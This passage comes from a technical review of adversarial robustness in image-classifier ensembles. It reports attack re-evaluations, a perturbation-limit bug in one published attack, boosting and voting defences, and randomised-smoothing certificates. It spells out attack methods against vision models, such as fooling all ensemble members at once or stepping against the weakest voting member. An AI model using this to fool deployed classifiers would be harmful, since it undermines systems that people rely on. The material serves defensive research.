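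On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues reduced the full defence's robust accuracy from 48% to 14%. Both this result and the CIFAR-10 result come from tests on 100 images. Given sampling error alone, the CIFAR-10 figure of 10.9% could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%, and the last improvement, of 0.4 points, is equivalent to less than one image. (The decimals presumably come from averaging over repeated predictions.) The original claim still fails, because the 51-point drop on CIFAR-10 is many times larger than the uncertainty. The 10.9% is also within the range that Ganz and colleagues measured for networks with readable gradients and no adversarial training.

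### The attackers' own mistake

The first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, from November 2024, reported accuracy close to zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) explains the error behind this result.

The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the image the previous round produced. The code limited the change in each round to 8/255, but measured it from the image at the start of that round instead of the original image. A pixel value of 100 could therefore rise to 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third. When Fort repeated the procedure, the largest changes from the original after each of the first four rounds were 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 brightness levels. Twenty rounds could change a pixel by up to 160 levels, or twenty times the limit, though the corrected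 version of the attackers' paper gives the excess as a factor of ten.

Changes this large prove nothing about robustness at 8/255, since 128 levels are already enough to turn every picture into the same grey square.

Fort found the bug by writing a new implementation of the attack that tracked the size of the change. Its results did not match the published ones, and he found the reason in the attackers' code. Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, around the time Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the defence at a NeurIPS workshop. Two days later, Tramèr publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake". The attackers repeated the attack within the size limit, replaced the near-zero figures with the ones above, and thanked Fort in the new version of their paper.

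Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the adversarial examples and checking them with a separate script. Such a script loads the original images from the dataset and the attacked ones from disk, and tests whether

$$\max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le \tfrac{8}{255}\quad\text{and}\quad 0\le x'_i\le 1$$

for every image. It then runs the unmodified defence on the saved files. The script has to be separate from the attack. A check inside the PGD function would have passed in all 20 rounds, because it would have compared each result with the same wrong starting image. Saved examples also let the defence's designers do the checking themselves, without having to rebuild the attack first.

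### Fort's position

Fort accepts that the defence is somewhat vulnerable to adaptive attacks but maintains that its robustness is "non-trivial". Fort wrote the note in response to the first version of the attack, but it contains two points that are also relevant to the corrected version.

One objection to the re-evaluation is that Zhang and colleagues tested a weaker model, taken from a public demonstration notebook. Fort attacked a self-ensemble built from all 54 layers of a ResNet152, within the proper limit, and measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. This doesn't contradict the 14% that Zhang and colleagues found, since the models differ and a figure measured on 100 images could easily be a few points off. It also supports the view that the first evaluation, in which Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 46.3% for a self-ensemble on CIFAR-100, was far too generous. Fort's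 new figure comes from one attack, so it is only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

The other point is what should count as a successful attack. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed two attacked images, a house that the model labelled a road and a sea that it labelled a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience agreed with the model. If a change of 8/255 really alters what people see, it is unfair to count the model's answer as an error, and robust accuracy underestimates how closely the model matches human vision.

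This is a reasonable objection to the $L_\infty$ limit, especially for small, blurry pictures. But it would have to apply to a large share of the successful attacks to make up for a fall from 62% to 11%, and Fort says only that such cases were not infrequent. Allowing for it would also benefit the other networks on RobustBench, whose scores depend on the same limit. To measure how much it matters, someone would have to show people all the successful examples from several defences, next to unaltered images of the same size, and let them choose from the full list of classes.

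## Which gains from ensembling survive stronger tests

Better attacks erased most of the gains described so far. MORA reduced the accuracy of most ensembles that lacked adversarial training to almost zero, and ARC removed the apparent advantage of boosted adversarial training. The few gains that have held up better are mostly small and come from ensembles whose members are already robust or from classifiers with a mathematical guarantee.

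### Combining weak defences

In 2017 it was unclear whether combining several weak defences could produce a strong one. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined three combinations. They assumed an attacker who knows every component, attacked all the components at once, and measured the average $L_2$ length of the successful changes to the input.

One of the combinations was Abbasi and Gagné's specialists+1 ensemble, which has $2K+1$ members for $K$ classes, or 21 for MNIST. One member is a generalist that chooses among all the classes, and the rest are specialists, two for each class. One specialist covers only the classes that FGSM most often causes that class to be mistaken for, and the other covers the remaining classes. If the generalist and every specialist that covers a class all predict it, the ensemble outputs that class. Otherwise the members vote,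 and a low share of votes for the winner suggests an adversarial example. Abbasi and Gagné assumed that no attacker could fool the generalist and all the specialists at the same time.

He and colleagues made exactly that the goal of their attack, which minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_{j:\,t\in U_j}J\big(F_j(x'),t\big).$$

Here $t$ is a randomly chosen target label, $U_j$ is the set of classes that member $F_j$ can predict, and $J$ is a penalty for not predicting $t$. The attack succeeded on every image. Every member that could predict the target label did, so the ensemble's confidence was as high as it could be. The changes had an average length of 2.50, compared with 1.38 for a single network. Even this 81% increase may overstate the ensemble's advantage, because the 1.38 seems to come from an easier attack that counted any wrong label as a success.

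The other two combinations detect adversarial examples. Feature squeezing compares the network's probabilities for an image with those for a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colour levels, and flags the image if the probabilities differ too much. The other combines three separately published detectors and flags an image if any of them does.

| Combination | No defence | Strongest part alone | All parts |
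|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Three detectors, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

On CIFAR-10, fooling the full feature-squeezing defence took smaller changes than fooling its colour reduction alone. A change that gets past the whole defence should usually fool the colour-reduced copy too, so the 0.95 for colour reduction alone probably reflects an inefficient attack. The three detectors also shared weaknesses, since examples made to evade one evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time.

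The combinations did make attacks somewhat harder, but the changes were still small. An ensemble probably needs members that are robust to begin with.

### Boosting robust members

Boosting trains members one after another, each to correct the mistakes of the ensemble so far. In *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, Zhang and colleagues look for the weights $Q$ on the members that maximise the correct label's smallest lead over all training images, wrong labels $y'$ and allowed changes:

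$$\max_{Q}\;\min_{(x,y),\;y'\ne y,\;\delta}\;\big[h_Q(x+\delta)\big]_y-\big[h_Q(x+\delta)\big]_{y'} ,$$

where $h_Q$ gives each label's weighted share of the votes. They prove when the solution is right on every allowed change to every training image. For any weighting of the images, wrong labels and changes, some available member must choose the correct label slightly more often than the wrong one. No single member has to withstand every change to an image, so in theory an ensemble can be robust where none of its members is. The theorem covers only training images, however, and finding suitable members is a separate problem.

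In the practical version, PGD attacks the average of the members trained so far, including the newest, which then trains on the resulting images. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 (the first member) | 81.3% | 51.9% |
| One ResNet-152 | 82.7% | 52.3% |
| Five ResNet-18s trained jointly | 82.6% | 51.7% |
| Five ResNet-18s, earlier boosting method | 82.8% | 53.3% |
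| Five ResNet-18s, margin boosting | 86.2% | 54.4% |

The ResNet-152 has slightly more weights than the five smaller networks together, so it is a fair single-model comparison. Margin boosting was more accurate by 2.1 points under attack and 3.5 points on clean images. Some of this gain may come from a new loss function, which on its own raised the accuracy of a single ResNet-18 from 51.0% to 51.9%.

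The study tested the ensembles only with 20-step PGD, not with AutoAttack or an attack designed for ensembles. In the same study, GAIR, a single-network defence, scored 59.0% under 100-step PGD but 44.0% under AutoAttack. A two-point gain under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence of greater robustness. The gain would be fairly easy to check, because the ensemble averages logits, and AutoAttack and MORA gave nearly the same results under that rule.

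### Voting among robust networks

Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, did design attacks for their own ensemble. They trained three networks, one with plain PGD adversarial training and the others with two variants, TRADES and MART. Adding the networks' logits gave 51.9% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, less than the MART network alone, because the PGD-trained network was often confidently wrong and outweighed the other two. A majority vote removes that problem, but it has no useful gradient.

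Their strongest attack works around the vote as follows:

1. Find the members that still give the correct label.
2. Choose the one that gives it the lowest probability.
3. Take one attack step against that member, and repeat until the majority is wrong.

They combined this procedure with the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack and compared the combination with the same attacks on the summed logits. RayS is a black-box attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. The perturbation limit was 0.03.

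| Voting members | Attack on summed logits | Attack on the weakest member | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES | 58.9% | 54.9% | 62.6% |
| Two TRADES, one PGD | 65.0% | 56.0% | 61.6% |
| PGD, MART and TRADES | 65.2% | 57.3% | 62.6% |

Replacing three similar members with three different ones appears to add 6.4 points under the ordinary attack but only 2.4 under the attack designed for voting ensembles. Most of the apparent benefit of diversity therefore came from the weakness of the ordinary attack. The remaining gain is modest. The ensemble of different members reaches 57.3%, which is 2.5 points above its best member, MART, at 54.9%. Voting among three TRADES networks added less than one point to the 54.1% of a single one.

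Devvrit and colleagues then tested all 35 possible trios from seven training methods. The best reached 59.8%, compared with 57.6% for its strongest member. That figure is slightly optimistic because they chose the best trio after testing all of them. They also did not test a single network three times as large, so it is unclear whether using the extra computation for one model would have worked better.

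The 57.3% could fall further because the study reports each attack's results separately instead of combining them image by image. The study also predates MORA, an attack that proved much stronger than PGD against a vote among adversarially trained DVERGE members.

### Members that learn from disagreement

Other methods let the members influence one another's adversarial training. Bui, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, define secure and insecure sets for each member and use them to limit how well attacks transfer. A newer method, CEAT, by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, concentrates on images about which the members disagree. With three members, an image matters more in training the first when the other two give its correct label different probabilities, $h_b$ and $h_c$. The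 weight is

$$e^{\mu|h_b-h_c|}.$$

With $\mu=5$, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a weight of about 20, while equal probabilities give a weight of 1. The weight multiplies a penalty on the difference between the first member's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image. The reasoning is that the first member has the deciding vote on images with a large weight.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.031. All the ensembles used adversarial training, including the older designs.

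| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| GAL | 79.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% |
| TRS | 80.4% | 45.7% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| FASTEN | 81.2% | 51.4% | 47.7% |
| CEAT | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

CEAT's lead over FASTEN, the next best, shrinks from 7.8 points under PGD to 4.0 under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues did not use an attack designed for ensembles, which might shrink the lead further because CEAT averages probabilities. On CIFAR-100, CEAT scored 27.7% under AutoAttack and FASTEN scored 22.3%.

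The CEAT paper compares its method only with other ensembles. As a rough comparison, a single large WideResNet in the margin-boosting study reached 53.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, after adversarial training that also perturbed the network's weights. The best RobustBench entry in 2024 reached 73.7%. The networks differ in size and training, so neither figure measures the value of ensembling, but CEAT clearly does not exceed what single networks or other defences have achieved.

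The results for ADP suggest that the robustness of ensembles comes from adversarial training rather than from their complex architecture, the explanation given in *Divided We Fall*. With adversarial training, ADP kept 36.1% accuracy here, at a larger perturbation limit than the one at which the original version fell to 0%. It still did worse than Mądry and colleagues' single network, which kept 44.0% under AutoAttack.

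### Can an ensemble do without adversarial training?

In the TU Wien master's thesis *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) looked for "zero-cost robustness", meaning state-of-the-art robustness from architecture alone. Jabary tested the Ensemble Everything Everywhere design, which has classifiers on intermediate layers, on CIFAR-10. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to about 25% under FGSM and could drop close to zero when PGD targeted the final or an intermediate layer. The thesis concludes that the design is promising but does not provide zero-cost robustness.

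Combining noisy images, shuffled resolutions and light FGSM training made the model far more resistant to attack. This gain is harder to interpret because both FGSM training and CrossMax can mask gradients. Attacks on the whole ensemble were also generally ineffective, which is consistent with the masking that *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* found in the same design.

Ensembles of adversarially trained models also look strong outside image classification. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports that attacks on network intrusion detectors succeeded 3% of the time against such an ensemble, 25% against adversarially trained single models and 56% against undefended ones. However, the ensemble consists of copies of the most robust single model, while the 25% appears to be an average over all the adversarially trained single models.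 The gain from combining models is therefore probably smaller than the drop from 25% to 3% suggests. The study concerns transferable attacks, so it also provides little evidence about attackers with full access to the ensemble.

### Turning accuracy in noise into a certificate

A better attack could undermine any of these results. A certificate proves a lower bound on robustness without relying on any attack, so masked gradients cannot inflate it.

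Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019, provides certificates for large networks. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label. Let $p$ be a lower confidence bound on the probability of that label. If $p$ is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label after any change with an $L_2$ length below

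$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and the network labels 84,500 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "cat" is at least 84.1%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.841)$ is about 1, the radius is about 0.5.

The formula matches the noise-distance relation for linear classifiers, because a flat decision boundary is the worst case. Changing the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The share of "cat" labels falls fastest if the cloud moves straight towards a flat boundary, and even then it stays at or above

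$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big).$$

In the example, a change of length 0.25 could reduce it to 69% at worst, and reaching 50% takes a change of 0.5. This holds for any network, however curved its boundaries are. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the network inside it may still fail after a tiny change to a noise-free image.

### Why averaging enlarges the radius

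Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, used an ensemble that averages logits as the network inside a smoothed classifier. The correct label's lead varies from one noisy copy to the next, and the prediction is wrong whenever that lead is negative. Averaging $k$ similar members leaves the mean lead unchanged but multiplies its variance by

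$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k},$$

where $\zeta$ is the correlation between different members' responses to the noise. The factor approaches $\zeta$ as the ensemble grows, so most of the benefit comes from the first few members.

If one network's lead has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the network is right on 84.1% of noisy copies. With ten members and $\zeta=0.5$, the variance falls to 0.55, accuracy on noisy copies rises to 91%, and the radius grows from 0.5 to about 0.67 (ignoring sampling error). If the mean lead is negative, the same reduction in variance makes the correct label rarer, so averaging helps only on images that the members tend to get right.

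The next table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.5$. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value. Consistency training penalises predictions that vary under noise, and SmoothAdv applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier.

| Training | Networks | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 |
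|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 6.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 10 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Consistency | 1 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 16.4% |
| Consistency | 10 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 19.8% |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 23.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 52.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 25.0% |

Ensembling helped most where training had reduced the variance least. The test used 500 images, so each image accounts for 0.2 percentage points and the smallest differences mean little. But the average certified radius rose for all three training methods, by 3% to 21%.

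Horváth and colleagues also compared ensembles with single networks that used as much computation, which most studies of ensembles don't do. With Gaussian training, three ResNet-20s achieved a larger average radius than one ResNet-110, with 47% as many weights in total. Giving a single network more noisy copies, so that it used as much computation as the ensemble, improved results only marginally at most radii. Extra copies make the estimate of $p$ more precise, while averaging models raises $p$ itself. These results are the strongest evidence that combining models can itself improve robustness.

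An ensemble can combine networks trained with different methods. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) does this and derives weights for the networks to reduce variance and increase the certified radius.

### Norm, radius and cost

These certificates cover $L_2$ changes, and also an $L_\infty$ limit if every change it allows fits within the certified radius. For images with many pixels, that requires a large radius. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, so the last column of the table also gives certified accuracy at that limit. The best figure is 25.0%. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while CEAT's 51.8% under AutoAttack is an upper bound at almost the same limit, so the two figures don't show which ensemble is more robust.

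The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, $p$ is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9 for $\sigma=0.5$. More noise raises this maximum but makes the images harder to recognise.

A full certificate for ten networks takes a million network evaluations per image. Horváth and colleagues reduced this number by fixing the target radius in advance and starting with 100 noisy copies, adding more only if the result was still unclear. They also skipped the remaining five networks whenever the first five agreed. Together, these changes made certification up to 67 times faster. A deployed system would still need to run the smoothed classifier on many noisy copies for every prediction, because the guarantee doesn't apply to a single pass through the ensemble.
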